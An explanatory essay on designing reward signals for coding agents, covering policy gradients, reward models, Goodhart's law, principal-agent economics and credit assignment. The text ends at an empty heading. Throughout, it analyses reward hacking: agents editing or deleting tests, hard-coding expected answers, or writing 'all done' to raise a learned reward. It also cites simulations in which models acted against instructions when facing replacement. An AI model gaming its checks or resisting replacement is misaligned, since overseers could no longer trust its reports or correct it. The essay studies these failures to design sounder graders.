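# Designing feedback and reward signals for learned systems: delay, gaming and loss of validity

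## How feedback on behaviour changes a learned system

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring what it does. The system tries something and receives a score, and a training algorithm then adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers have trained robots and Go-playing programs this way, and the leading large language models (the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants) now go through at least one stage of reinforcement learning.

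Training a system on feedback means that nobody has to write down how to do the task; somebody only has to recognise good work. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) based the research programme in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They also pointed out that software engineering, unlike a video game, has no built-in score, and that the objective of a real job exists only in the intentions of whoever wants it done. A designer therefore has to construct a score, and training then raises that score whether or not it matches those intentions.

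A coding agent is a language model that can read files, run commands and edit code. Suppose one is given a software project with a bug and submits a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. A program then runs the project's tests on the patched version. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. In *CodeLift*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call this pass-all-tests reward a standard recipe for training software agents.

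### One turn of the loop

The agent's policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat as a small example. The situation is the room temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. At first the thermostat switches at random and the temperature swings wildly. After many trials, it heats when the room is cold. The coding agent has far more situations and actions. It also starts from a language model that already writes plausible code, so training shifts existing probabilities instead of building a skill from nothing.

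A policy assigns probabilities to actions, so an agent can write different patches for the same bug on different attempts, and it explores through this randomness. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992), which introduced the REINFORCE family of algorithms, assumes that the learner searches by randomly varying its own output. Behaviour that the policy never produces never gets a score, so an elegant repair that the agent would write once in a billion attempts will in practice receive no reward. The same is true of a clever way of fooling the tests, until the agent happens to find it.

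Next, the judge, which is whatever produces the score, records only part of what happened. A test suite records which tests pass, but not whether the patch is unreadable or breaks a feature that has no test. The score then discards some of what the judge recorded. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe a system they built at Meta. A script turns the raw test output into a table that lists each test as a pass or a fail, and a repair counts as a success only if it passes all the specified tests. Under such a rule, a patch that fails one test out of two hundred scores the same as an empty one.

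The training algorithm uses the scores to update the policy, and the updated policy makes the next batch of attempts, which become the next training data. (Data that comes from the same version of the policy that is being updated is called on-policy.) The scores therefore influence which patches are scored later. After a thousand updates, a test suite that caught the first version's typical mistakes will be run on rather different patches.

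### The update

The update is usually performed with a policy gradient. The training algorithm takes an action the policy has just tried and finds the small change to the model's parameters that would make that action more likely. It makes that change if the action scored better than the average for that situation, and the opposite change if it scored worse. The further the score is from the average, the larger the change.

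$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \, A(s,a) \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

θ stands for the parameters, α for the step size, and π for the policy, with π(a | s) the probability of action *a* in situation *s*. The gradient term is the direction of change in θ that makes *a* more likely. A is the advantage, which measures how much better the action did than average, and it is the only term that carries information about how good the action was. Williams proved that updates of this form, averaged over the policy's random choices, follow the slope of the expected reward.

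Suppose the agent has two candidate patches for a bug, one that fixes it and one that does not. The policy has an adjustable number, called a logit, for each patch. It turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. Both logits start at 0, so each patch has probability 0.50. The working patch earns a reward of 1 and the other earns 0, so the average reward is 0.5.

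*Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact expected step for problems of this kind. When every action has its own logit, each logit changes by the step size, times the action's probability, times its reward minus the average reward. With a step size of 1, the repair's logit rises by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the dud's falls by 0.25. After the softmax, the repair's probability is about 0.62, and it rises to about 0.73 after a second step and 0.80 after a third.

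That is the expected step, but a real run samples attempts, which is why the formula uses an advantage instead of the raw reward. With raw rewards, sampling the repair moves the logits by 0.5 each way, and sampling the dud moves nothing because its reward is 0. The average is correct, but each step is either twice the average or zero. Subtracting the average reward of 0.5 first makes each step the same size. Sampling the repair then moves the logits by 0.25 each way, and sampling the dud produces the same change because its negative advantage lowers its own probability. Williams's result holds for any baseline that does not depend on the action taken, so the subtraction leaves the average step unchanged. For language models, as Lambert describes, trainers often estimate the baseline by sampling several attempts at the same prompt and comparing each one with the rest.

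### When editing the tests also pays

If the agent can also edit the test files, it can delete the failing check, leave the bug in place, and still receive a reward of 1. It can now repair the bug (reward 1), submit a fix that doesn't work (0), or edit the tests (1). If each action starts with a probability of one third, a single expected step of size 1 raises repairing the bug and editing the tests to 0.37 each and lowers submitting the bad fix to 0.26. The first two rise equally because they earn the same reward and the formula has no term for how the agent earned it.

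Equal starting probabilities are an optimistic assumption, though. On a hard bug, the policy might find the repair 10% of the time, edit the tests 30% of the time and fail the other 60%. One step then raises test-editing from 30% to 38% and the repair from 10% to 11%. The expected step weights each action by its current probability, so the more likely of two equally rewarded actions gains more. If the starting probabilities were reversed, the repair would gain more, but on hard problems one would expect the policy to start out more likely to edit the tests.

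Training for longer does not fix this either. Lin and colleagues assume in their convergence proofs that no two actions have the same average reward, which guarantees a single best action. But this grader gives the highest reward both to repairing the bug and to editing the tests, which leaves the bug in place. Once the failed attempts have disappeared, every attempt earns 1. The average is then also 1, so all the advantages are zero and the mixture of repairs and edited tests stops changing.

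Wei and colleagues' pipeline restores the original test files before running them, so an agent gains nothing by editing them. It also wipes the project's version history, where the agent could otherwise look up the correct code. Both changes to the grader address shortcuts that someone had already thought of.

### Where the score comes from

A verifiable reward is a score that a program computes, such as the result of a test suite or a check of the final answer to a mathematics problem. Such scores are repeatable and take few resources to compute, and an agent cannot raise them by sounding confident. But a program can verify only what somebody has managed to express as a program, which excludes much of what makes a patch good, such as whether it is clear and fits the way the rest of the code works.

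For those qualities designers turn to human preferences. People usually find it easier to choose between two outputs than to put a number on one, so the raw data are pairs with a winner. A reward model, typically a language model modified to output one number, then learns to score outputs so that the winners come out higher. The standard recipe uses the Bradley-Terry model of choice, in which the probability that a person prefers output 1 to output 2 depends only on the difference between their scores:

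$$P(1 \text{ preferred to } 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

If two outputs have equal scores, the reward model predicts that people will choose each one half the time. With a gap of 1, it predicts that they will choose the higher-scoring output 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2, 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible, and after that it can score outputs that nobody has read. Only the differences between scores matter, since adding 10 to all of them changes no prediction. More seriously, the model assumes that every output has one underlying strength. If half the reviewers like terse patches and the other half like thorough comments, the reward model combines their preferences into a single scale that may describe neither group.

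An AI judge replaces the person with another language model, which picks the better of two outputs or marks one output against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that prompt. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs about a dollar or more, and an AI judgement less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but have little bias, and AI data are the reverse. Bias can be the bigger problem in training, because noise tends to cancel over thousands of updates, while a consistent bias, say towards longer patches, pushes the policy the same way every time.

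Designers can combine these sources but often don't. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, found that existing approaches typically optimise only part of what matters. They use tests for correctness, similarity to a reference solution, or a learned preference model for the more subjective qualities.

### The KL penalty

Whatever the source of the score, designers commonly add a term that holds the policy near its starting point. They keep a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training, the reference policy, and maximise

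$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the expected reward. The second is the KL divergence, which measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the reference policy's. It is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old, and it is zero when the two policies match. In the two-patch example, the divergence is about 0.03 after the first step from 0.50 to 0.62, and 0.69 at certainty. The number β sets how heavily the divergence is penalised.

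Lambert derives the policy that maximises this objective. Its probabilities are the reference probabilities, each multiplied by *e* to the power r/β and then rescaled to add up to 1. For the two patches, the repair has a probability of 0.73 when β = 1 and above 0.999 when β = 0.1.

Under the same formula, two actions with the same reward get the same multiplier, so the odds between them stay where the reference policy had them. If the reference policy produces 10% repairs, 30% edited tests and 60% duds, the optimum with β = 1 is roughly 16%, 48% and 36%. Edited tests are still three times as common as repairs, and no choice of β changes that. At the optimum, the penalty therefore prevents the drift towards the more common action that the plain update produced, but it cannot favour repairs over edited tests. How much it protects against edited tests depends on how rarely the model produced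 them before training.

### The true objective and the proxy

The designers of the coding agent want software that works for its users and keeps working, in code that other programmers can maintain. Nobody can measure all of this true objective, so the designers use a proxy, a measurable signal that stands in for it. Here the proxy is passing tests. Leike and colleagues gave older examples of the gap between objective and proxy, including the standard automatic scores for translations and generated images, which yield degenerate results when a system optimises them directly.

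Even one test suite contains several possible proxies. Xu and colleagues point out that an all-or-nothing reward gives a nearly correct patch the same score as a hopeless one. They find that the natural alternative, rewarding the fraction of tests passed, is also unreliable, because one feature may have a single difficult test while another has a hundred trivial ones, many of which passed before the agent changed anything. If 99 of 100 tests already pass, an agent that does nothing scores 0.99.

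A proxy is useful as long as most of the behaviour it scores highly is behaviour the designers want. They can check this on the coding agent's current patches, but training changes the patches it writes, so the result may no longer hold. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to lose its value once it becomes a target. For the coding agent, this can happen in three ways.

Suppose a coding agent's patch passes every test, but the bug it was meant to fix returns a month later. The agent received a reward of 1 when the tests passed, and the update made similar patches more likely. By the time users report the crash, the policy has been updated many more times. Withholding every reward for a month would avoid this mistake, but each score would then describe a version of the agent that no longer exists. The training method would also still have to attribute the late result to whichever of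 several hundred commands caused it.

Suppose a coding agent is rewarded when its patch passes the tests, and it edits the tests instead of fixing the bug. The reward is immediate and correct under the grader's rule, but the bug remains. Restoring the original test files prevents this, but it does not prevent a patch that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers only for those.

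As the agent improves, the tests become too easy. When every attempt at a bug passes, every advantage is zero and the policy stops learning from that bug, even though some of the patches are still much better than others. Wei and colleagues had to account for this because one model in their system both inserts the bugs and repairs them. They set the reward for inserting a valid bug at −0.8 if the repair attempts all succeeded or all failed, and made it highest for bugs the agent could fix only occasionally.

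## Lessons from managing employees, and where the comparison fails

Managers faced a version of the coding agent's problem long before coding agents existed. They see part of what an employee does, attach pay or comments to that part, and hope the whole job improves. Economists, psychologists and management researchers have studied the results for decades. Some of their findings also apply to learned systems, but others depend on employees understanding what their manager wants and caring what happens next.

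### Paying for the wrong behaviour

*On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of a 1975 article, describes organisations that reward one behaviour while wanting another. In the claims department of one large American insurance company, new staff soon learned the office rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" The company judged accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint, and policyholders complained if they received too little but usually kept quiet if they received too much. The clerks often could not tell from a doctor's statement which of two operations the patient had had, and writing to ask would have lowered the share of claims they paid within two days, which the company also measured.

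The annual raise did little to change this. Outstanding work earned 5%, ordinary work 4%, and gross negligence 3%. But an employee who was absent or late three times in six months could lose the whole raise, so the company got good attendance.

In the insurance case, the measure picked up errors in only one direction. Sometimes the evaluator is also paid more for one answer than the other. In Broward County, Florida, a psychiatrist who examined an elderly or disabled person for a competency hearing earned $325 for finding the person incapacitated and $125 for finding them competent. Of the 598 proceedings that the county began and completed in 1993, 570 (95%) ended in a finding of incapacity. Without a similar county that paid equal fees, it is hard to say how much of this the fees caused.

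Kerr gives four reasons why such systems are common. Managers like simple numbers, even when the numbers describe the work badly. They notice the visible parts of a job and overlook the rest. Some privately want the behaviour they claim to discourage, and some put fairness or morality ahead of efficiency. He advises managers to start by finding out which behaviours they reward, and expects most to be surprised.

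Kerr's critics thought he overstated how much reward systems shape people's behaviour. *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* (1994) argues that no organisation can take over responsibility for its members' goodness. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) makes a related complaint about the accounting research that followed Kerr, much of which assumed that measuring and paying for a behaviour was enough to obtain it. Kerr himself accepts that some employees will do good work whatever the formal rewards. An employer who relies on this depends on qualities that the employees brought with them.

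### The unmeasured half of the job

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) showed that paying employees according to an accurate measure can do harm if the measure covers only part of the job. A good measure, which Kerr's cases might suggest is all managers need, is therefore not always enough. The paper belongs to principal-agent theory, the branch of economics about a principal who wants work done and an agent who does it.

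Suppose a programmer has ten hours to split between fixing bugs, which the employer can count, and keeping the code readable, which the employer cannot measure. The value of the work is the hours on one task multiplied by the hours on the other. On a fixed wage, the programmer has no financial reason to prefer either task and agrees to spend five hours on each, which gives a value of 25. The employer then adds a bonus for every bug fixed. An hour on bugs now pays more than an hour on readability, so the programmer spends all ten hours on bugs and the value falls to 0. A bigger bonus might persuade the programmer to work twelve hours, but the value would still be 0 because none of those hours would go to readability.

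Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a general version of this. If the job is worthless when the worker neglects the unmeasured task, and effort on one task is a perfect substitute for effort on the other, the best linear pay scheme is a fixed wage, even for a worker who does not mind risk. The proof also assumes that people will do some work without a bonus. Most earlier models assumed that they would not, so in those models a fixed wage would produce no work.

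When the tasks compete less directly, some bonus is worth paying. For a perfectly accurate measure of task 1 and no measure of task 2, the best bonus on task 1 is

$$\alpha_1 = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on each task. C₁₂ is how fast the worker's cost of extra effort on one task rises with effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how fast the cost of extra effort on task 2 rises with effort on that same task. If B₁ and B₂ are both 1, the best bonus is 1 when the tasks do not interfere, 0.5 when C₁₂ is half of C₂₂, and 0 when C₁₂ equals C₂₂. If working on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be larger than 1. If the measure is noisy and the worker dislikes risk, the best bonus is closer to zero.

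The theory may explain why contracts for remodelling a home rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, while commercial construction contracts often do. Commercial buyers can specify and check quality, so a builder in a hurry is less able to cut corners. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge another plausible explanation, that homeowners often change the design halfway through, which would make a deadline unworkable.

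They also suggest two remedies that don't require changing the measure. An employer can put the easily measured tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and those that are hard to measure in another. Or the employer can restrict the activities that compete for the worker's attention, which matters most when performance is hard to measure.

### When feedback makes performance worse

Managers also give feedback that isn't tied to pay. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) is a meta-analysis of research in which people were told how they had done on a task. It covers 607 effect sizes and 23,663 observations. According to a review by the Center for Evidence-Based Management (CEBMa), these came from 131 controlled studies with 12,652 participants, which means many participants supplied more than one observation.

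Feedback improved performance by an average of 0.41 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who received feedback did better than about 66% of those who did not. But feedback lowered performance in more than a third of the 607 cases (38%, or about 230, according to the handbook *Performance Management*).

Neither sampling error nor the difference between praise and criticism could explain the negative results. In a later summary, Kluger and DeNisi reported that feedback about success and feedback about failure had similar effects on average. The negative results may arise partly because people judge the feedback they get. *Performance Management* warns that employees may consider it inaccurate or useless, and become discouraged or angry.

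### Paying before the result is known

Employers often have to pay employees before the result they want arrives. *Rethinking Performance Measurement* (Meyer, 2002) defines a firm's economic performance as its future cash flow. Managers can't observe that yet, so they have to use current measures that predicted later results in the past. A charity that wants to raise $1 million and has $500,000 halfway through its annual campaign can be fairly confident of reaching its goal if previous campaigns followed the same pattern. If it doubles its goal, past campaigns are a much poorer guide.

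An employer can also wait to pay until the result is known. Kerr gives the example of promising a neighbour's boy five dollars for mowing the lawn and paying him after inspecting it. He then compares American soldiers in the Second World War, who went home when the war was won, with those in Vietnam, who went home when their tour of duty ended. He argues that only the first rule gave soldiers a reason to obey dangerous orders. He admits that this is somewhat oversimplified, and the two wars differed in many other ways. Waiting can also create bad incentives. American whistleblowers can collect up to 30% of the amount of a fraud, which gives them a reason to let it grow before they report it.

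Holmstrom and Milgrom describe how letting a worker own the asset makes later results matter to the worker without delaying pay. A franchisee who owns a restaurant loses money later if the business deteriorates. At McDonald's and Burger King, franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the rest, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit incentive pay. Their model predicts this pattern, because a manager with a strong sales bonus and no stake in the restaurant's future value would have a reason to neglect that value.

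### How measures run down

A measure can work well when a manager introduces it but become less useful over time. This can produce a performance paradox, which *The Performance Paradox in the Public Sector* (van Thiel and Leeuw, 2002) defines as a weak correlation between performance indicators and performance itself. The paper draws on Meyer and Gupta (1994), who identified four processes that make indicators deteriorate.

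In positive learning, people get better at the job until nearly everyone scores well and the indicator no longer identifies poor performers. In perverse learning, they find out which parts of the job are measured and concentrate on those, or manipulate the figures. In selection, an organisation replaces its poor performers with better ones, which leaves smaller differences to measure. In suppression, people ignore real differences in performance.

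Meyer (2003), in *The running down of performance measures*, adds that as scores on a measure improve, they usually become less spread out, whether or not the underlying performance has improved. When everyone's scores converge near the top, a manager therefore cannot tell from the scores alone whether staff are doing the job better or have only learned to score well.

Van Thiel and Leeuw's example of perverse learning comes from the British National Health Service, which had agreed that patients should wait no more than two years for an operation. Average waiting times appeared to fall, but patients waited as long as before. Waiting time was measured only from the first hospital consultation, and hospitals were postponing consultations.

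In the Netherlands, an indicator made police performance look worse than it was. The percentage of crimes solved was falling, even though more offenders were being arrested, prosecuted and punished. Crime had become more violent, but the indicator gave serious and minor crimes the same weight. The police were also arresting more groups for offences such as vandalism, which meant fewer solved crimes per arrested person. Nobody had manipulated the figures, but the crimes had changed, and the researchers who studied the case concluded that the indicator should be replaced.

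Meyer and Gupta recommend using several uncorrelated indicators that vary over time but remain comparable. If two indicators are uncorrelated, a trick that raises one will not usually raise the other. Van Thiel and Leeuw warn that too many indicators can also cause trouble, because people who are measured heavily learn what their superiors look at. They suggest checking the reported figures against outside sources, such as an ombudsman or a panel of clients.

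### How training differs from managing

An employee decides how to respond to feedback. A manager can explain that the bonus is for working software and that deleting a failing test does not count, and a programmer who understands this can apply it to tricks the manager never mentioned. In training, the model does not decide how to respond to a reward, because the update makes the rewarded action more likely whatever the designers intended. Trainers can give a language model written feedback that explains what they want, but the numerical reward contains no explanation.

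We can therefore infer little about training from Kluger and DeNisi's percentages. A person may resent a score and do worse, but a small enough policy-gradient step raises the score on average. This reliability makes a badly chosen score more dangerous, because training will raise it even where some employees would have ignored it.

Most people dislike work, at least past some point, but AI agents need not. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) suggests that designers might be able to write reward functions that prevent shirking and make monitoring unnecessary. That would solve the problem of effort, but a hardworking agent can still game its reward, for example by editing the tests used to evaluate it.

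Training can change more than the behaviour being scored. A company that pays a programmer for careless code would not expect the programmer to start giving harmful advice on unrelated matters, but this can happen with a language model. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who trained a model to write security vulnerabilities into code. The resulting model also suggested that a user with marital problems hire an assassin, which the original model did not do.

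Copying makes mistakes more serious too. When one employee finds a loophole, the others may not hear of it or may refuse to use it, but every copy of a policy has the same tendencies. Hadfield and Koh point out that the mistakes of copied agents may be correlated, in which case they do not average out. On the other hand, developers can run the same policy on the same bug a thousand times to see what it does. If they notice that an update has given it a bad habit, they can go back to an earlier version.

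### Whether smarter agents are harder to manage

Principal-agent theory still has uses despite these differences. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue that the theory fits systems in which one language model supervises others. An agent that has read a hundred files has information its supervisor lacks, which economists call hidden information. The supervisor also may not see how the agent reached its answer, which is a form of hidden action.

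One example of hidden action is a gold mine whose owner cannot see how hard the miner works. A good find is worth $2,000 and a bad one $500, and hard work raises the chance of a good find from one third to two thirds. With no bonus, the miner shirks and the owner expects $1,000. A $100 bonus for a good find is enough to make the miner work hard, and the owner then expects about $1,433 after paying it.

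The miner shirks because effort is unpleasant. For language models, Rauba and colleagues point to a different source of conflict, citing simulations in which models acted against their instructions when they learned that they faced replacement. These simulations show that a conflict can arise in a scenario built to produce one, but they are weaker evidence about ordinary coding work. The theory can still apply to a coding agent with no wish to survive, because a reward that the agent can raise by editing the tests is enough to create the conflict.

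The economist Robin Hanson thinks the same theory is reassuring. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* he responds to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had warned that powerful systems pursuing easily measured goals could gradually leave people with no real control over society. Hanson reads this as a claim about agency failure, where a principal gets less than they want from an agent, and agency rents, the extra that agents can earn because nobody sees everything they know and do. He expects both to grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work, so if AI agents did twice as much for us, we would lose about twice as much to imperfect delegation and still gain overall.

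He adds that economists have found many things that make agents harder to manage, such as noisy information about results, but that greater intelligence is not one of them. Economists typically model agents as perfectly rational and still find that they earn only modest rents. He doubts that a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing advisers would be worse off with more capable ones. He says that anyone who thinks AI is different should have to show why.

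The weakness of those models is that they assume the principal knows every action the agent could take, even though she usually cannot see which one it took. Suppose the designer of a coding agent believes that it can only fix the bug or fail to fix it. If that were true, rewarding passing tests would be a perfect contract, and a smarter agent would be better. But if the agent can also edit the tests, the same contract rewards it for making them pass without fixing the bug. A more capable agent will probably find more actions that the designer never considered, so "all else equal" does not hold in practice when intelligence increases. A model that gives the principal a complete list of actions excludes this problem by assumption, so the modest rents it predicts are not evidence that the problem is small.

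The young monarch is also an unusual case for this theory, because economists have rarely modelled a principal who reasons less well than the agent, and most of their models assume that someone can enforce the contract. Still, these gaps do not prove Christiano right. If a modeller adds a harmful action that the principal has overlooked, harm follows almost automatically from that assumption. Competition between agents can also keep rents down, and AI agents are cheap to copy. Experiments are needed to find out how often a real agent finds an overlooked action and how much damage results.

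### Contracts with gaps

Economists have a theory of incomplete contracts, which are contracts that do not say what should happen in every case. Real contracts are always incomplete. Hadfield and Koh, citing earlier work by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, compare a reward function to such a contract. The designer cannot specify the right reward for every possible action, so even when an agent is clearly optimising something, the designer cannot be sure what it is.

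Employment works despite these gaps because people fill them in. Hadfield and Koh describe relational contracts, informal understandings that hold because both sides value the future relationship. Nobody's employment contract forbids deleting a failing test and reporting the bug as fixed, but a programmer knows from shared norms that this is cheating, and also knows that colleagues would find out and that the next employer might hear of it.

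A language model is trained on a great deal of text about those norms and may follow them by default. But if cheating earns more reward than honest work, training makes cheating more likely, even when the model could explain why it is wrong. A policy in training also has no career to protect. Hadfield and Koh discuss giving deployed AI agents registered identities and records of past conduct, so that a bad reputation could have consequences for them. They also warn that agents might be able to erase or falsify those records.

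### Applying the lessons to a coding agent

Kerr's first piece of advice is easier to follow when training a system than when managing employees. Before training begins, a developer can write a real fix, a useless patch and a patch that edits the tests, then run the grader on all three to see which ones it rewards. A manager can't test a bonus scheme this way, because employees differ from one another and would remember the trial.

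The multitask warning also applies. If the reward counts only passing tests, and quick, unreadable patches pass more often than careful ones, training will make the code less readable. But a fixed wage does not work as a remedy, because its equivalent for a model is a constant reward, which teaches the model nothing and leaves its code as readable as it was before. A constant reward may still be the best choice when nobody can score the part of the job that matters most, but the model will not improve.

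Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedies are more useful. A developer can restrict a competing activity by having the grader restore the original test files before running them, much as an employer might forbid private business during working hours. A developer can also separate jobs by training one model to fix bugs, where tests measure success fairly well, and leaving judgements about design to a person or another model not rewarded for passing tests.

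Deferred pay mostly does not carry over to learned systems, because it works through anticipation. A boy paid to mow a lawn works carefully today because he expects an inspection later. A reward that has not yet arrived does not change a learned system's policy, unless earlier training has already taught the system to act in anticipation of such rewards. Without that training, a coding agent keeps writing the same kind of patch until the late result comes in.

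All four running-down processes have counterparts in training. The agent can become so good that every patch passes, or it can learn to exploit the tests. Selection occurs when developers keep only the version with the highest score. An all-or-nothing reward suppresses differences from the start. Meyer and Gupta's advice to use several uncorrelated measures, and to change them over time, makes sense here too. Developers have an advantage over managers, because they can save old versions of the policy and score them again on the new measure.

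## Assigning credit when one result follows many actions

A coding agent may read dozens of files, run the tests several times and rewrite its patch before the grader returns a pass or a fail. The training algorithm must use that one result to determine which actions to make more likely. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on this credit assignment problem in language models. In one setup it cites, agents fixing real software bugs averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes) per attempt.

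### The same blame for fifty steps

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way to train language models, does not try to divide the score among the steps. It samples a group of attempts at the same task and gives attempt *i* the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

R is the attempt's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The algorithm applies the same advantage to every token the agent wrote during the attempt.

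Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at a bug and two of them pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. One of the failures took 50 steps. In 49 of them the agent reproduced the crash, found the faulty function and wrote a correct fix, but in the other it overwrote a configuration file, and the tests failed. All 50 steps get −0.58, so the update discourages the 49 good steps as strongly as the mistake.

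Some of this blame cancels across the group. If all eight attempts opened the right file, that action gets 1.73 twice and −0.58 six times, which adds up to zero. An action that helps will appear more often in the passing attempts, so GRPO makes it more likely on average, but that average can take many attempts to emerge. Suppose rereading the error message raises the chance of a pass from 20% to 30%, and four of the eight attempts do it. The update then makes rereading more likely in about 47% of such groups and doesn't change it in 31%. In the other 22%, it makes rereading less likely because the four attempts that skipped it happened to pass more often.

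Zhang estimates that the variance of the update grows in proportion to the number of decisions that share a score. With 100 decisions per score instead of 10, training would therefore need about ten times as many attempts for the same precision. One reported consequence is the "echo trap", in which agents trained on whole-attempt scores end up repeatedly calling the same tool with the same parameters.

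### Discounting

One simple adjustment is to shrink a reward the longer it arrives after the action. The designer picks a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and multiplies a reward that comes *k* steps later by γ<sup>*k*</sup>. With γ at 0.99, a reward 50 steps away keeps about 61% of its size. At 1,000 steps it keeps about 0.004%, so the opening moves of a very long task would get practically no credit for the final result. Raising γ to 0.999 leaves 37% after 1,000 steps, but it also brings back noise from everything that happened in between.

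Discounting assigns credit by how close an action is to the reward, regardless of whether the action caused it. With γ = 0.99, if the agent identifies the bug at step 5 of 50 and writes a summary at step 50, the summary gets full credit and identifying the bug gets 64%. Discounting can also change which behaviour is best. Suppose ten extra steps of checking raise the chance of a pass from 80% to 85%. Those steps multiply the reward by 0.90, so the careful route is worth 0.77 and the quick one 0.80, and training favours skipping the checks.

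### Temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference (TD) learning keeps a running estimate of how well an attempt is going. A value function V(s) predicts the reward still to come from situation *s*. After each step, the algorithm compares the old prediction with what it now knows:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here *r* is any reward received on that step and *s′* is the new situation. If δ, the TD error, is positive, the step went better than predicted.

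Suppose a repair has three stages: the agent has reproduced the crash, has found the faulty function, and has written a patch. The patch passes and earns 1. All predictions start at 0, there is no discount, and each update moves a prediction by half the TD error. Three successful attempts change the predictions as follows.

| | Crash reproduced | Function found | Patch written |
|---|---|---|---|
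| After attempt 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After attempt 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| After attempt 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

On the first attempt, only the last stage's value changes, because the predictions at all the earlier stages are 0 and so is the prediction that follows each of them. On the second attempt, the value of finding the function also rises, because it leads to a stage now worth 0.5. Credit moves back one stage per successful attempt, so it would take 50 successful attempts to reach the start of a 50-step chain. Practical versions speed this up by combining the TD errors of several later steps.

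Good predictions of success can show which action was a mistake. Suppose the estimated chance of success is 0.5 at the start, 0.6 after the agent reproduces the crash, and 0.8 after it finds the function. The estimate falls to 0.1 when the agent overwrites the configuration file. The attempt then fails. The TD errors are +0.1, +0.2, −0.7 and −0.1. If the algorithm uses them as advantages, it reinforces the first two actions even though the attempt failed, and it penalizes overwriting the file most.

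All this depends on the predictions, which normally come from a second trained model called a critic. A critic for a large language model takes a lot of memory and can be inaccurate when rewards are rare. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces earlier results on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. With a 7-billion-parameter model, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses a critic, completed 80.4% of tasks, and GRPO, which does not, completed 77.6%. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, PPO completed 54.4% and GRPO 72.8%, which suggests that a poor critic can be worse than none.

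### Bonuses for progress

A designer who doesn't trust a critic might reward visible progress instead, for example by giving the agent 0.1 each time a failing test starts to pass. But the agent could then break and fix the same test twenty times for a total reward of 2, which is twice the reward for fixing the bug.

Potential-based shaping closes this loophole. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, cite Ng and colleagues' 1999 work for it. The designer gives each situation a potential Φ, a number for how promising it looks, and pays on every step

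$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose the potential is 0.1 for each relevant test that currently passes, with no discount. Fixing a test then adds 0.1 to the reward and breaking it subtracts 0.1, so repeatedly breaking and fixing the same test gains nothing. Over a whole attempt, the bonuses add up to the final potential minus the starting one, because each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once. If the designer sets the final potential to 0, the total is minus the starting potential, whatever the agent did. Every policy's score therefore changes by the same amount, and the best policy stays the same. With a discount, the bonuses are discounted too and cancel in the same way.

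If the designer forgets to set the final potential to 0, an agent that gives up with three of four tests passing keeps a bonus of 0.3, which makes partial fixes more attractive than intended. Shaping also does not fix a bad reward, so if editing the tests earned as much as a repair before shaping, it still does afterwards.

Shaping helps because the bonus arrives at the step that made the progress. An algorithm that adds up the rewards over the whole attempt, as GRPO does, loses that timing. Every attempt at the same bug has the same total bonus, so the bonus cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group mean. Shaping therefore needs a training method that gives different steps different advantages.

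RUDDER, a 2019 method by Arjona-Medina and colleagues, learns the measure of progress from data. It trains a model to predict the final reward from an unfinished attempt, then gives each step a reward equal to the change in that prediction. In the configuration-file example, accurate predictions would produce rewards equal to the TD errors. But the predictor learns from completed attempts, so information about the result does not have to pass back one stage at a time.

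A step can change the prediction without affecting the result. If the agent tends to write "all done" shortly before it passes, the predictor may learn to predict a pass from those words, and training would then reward the agent for writing them.

### Scoring each step

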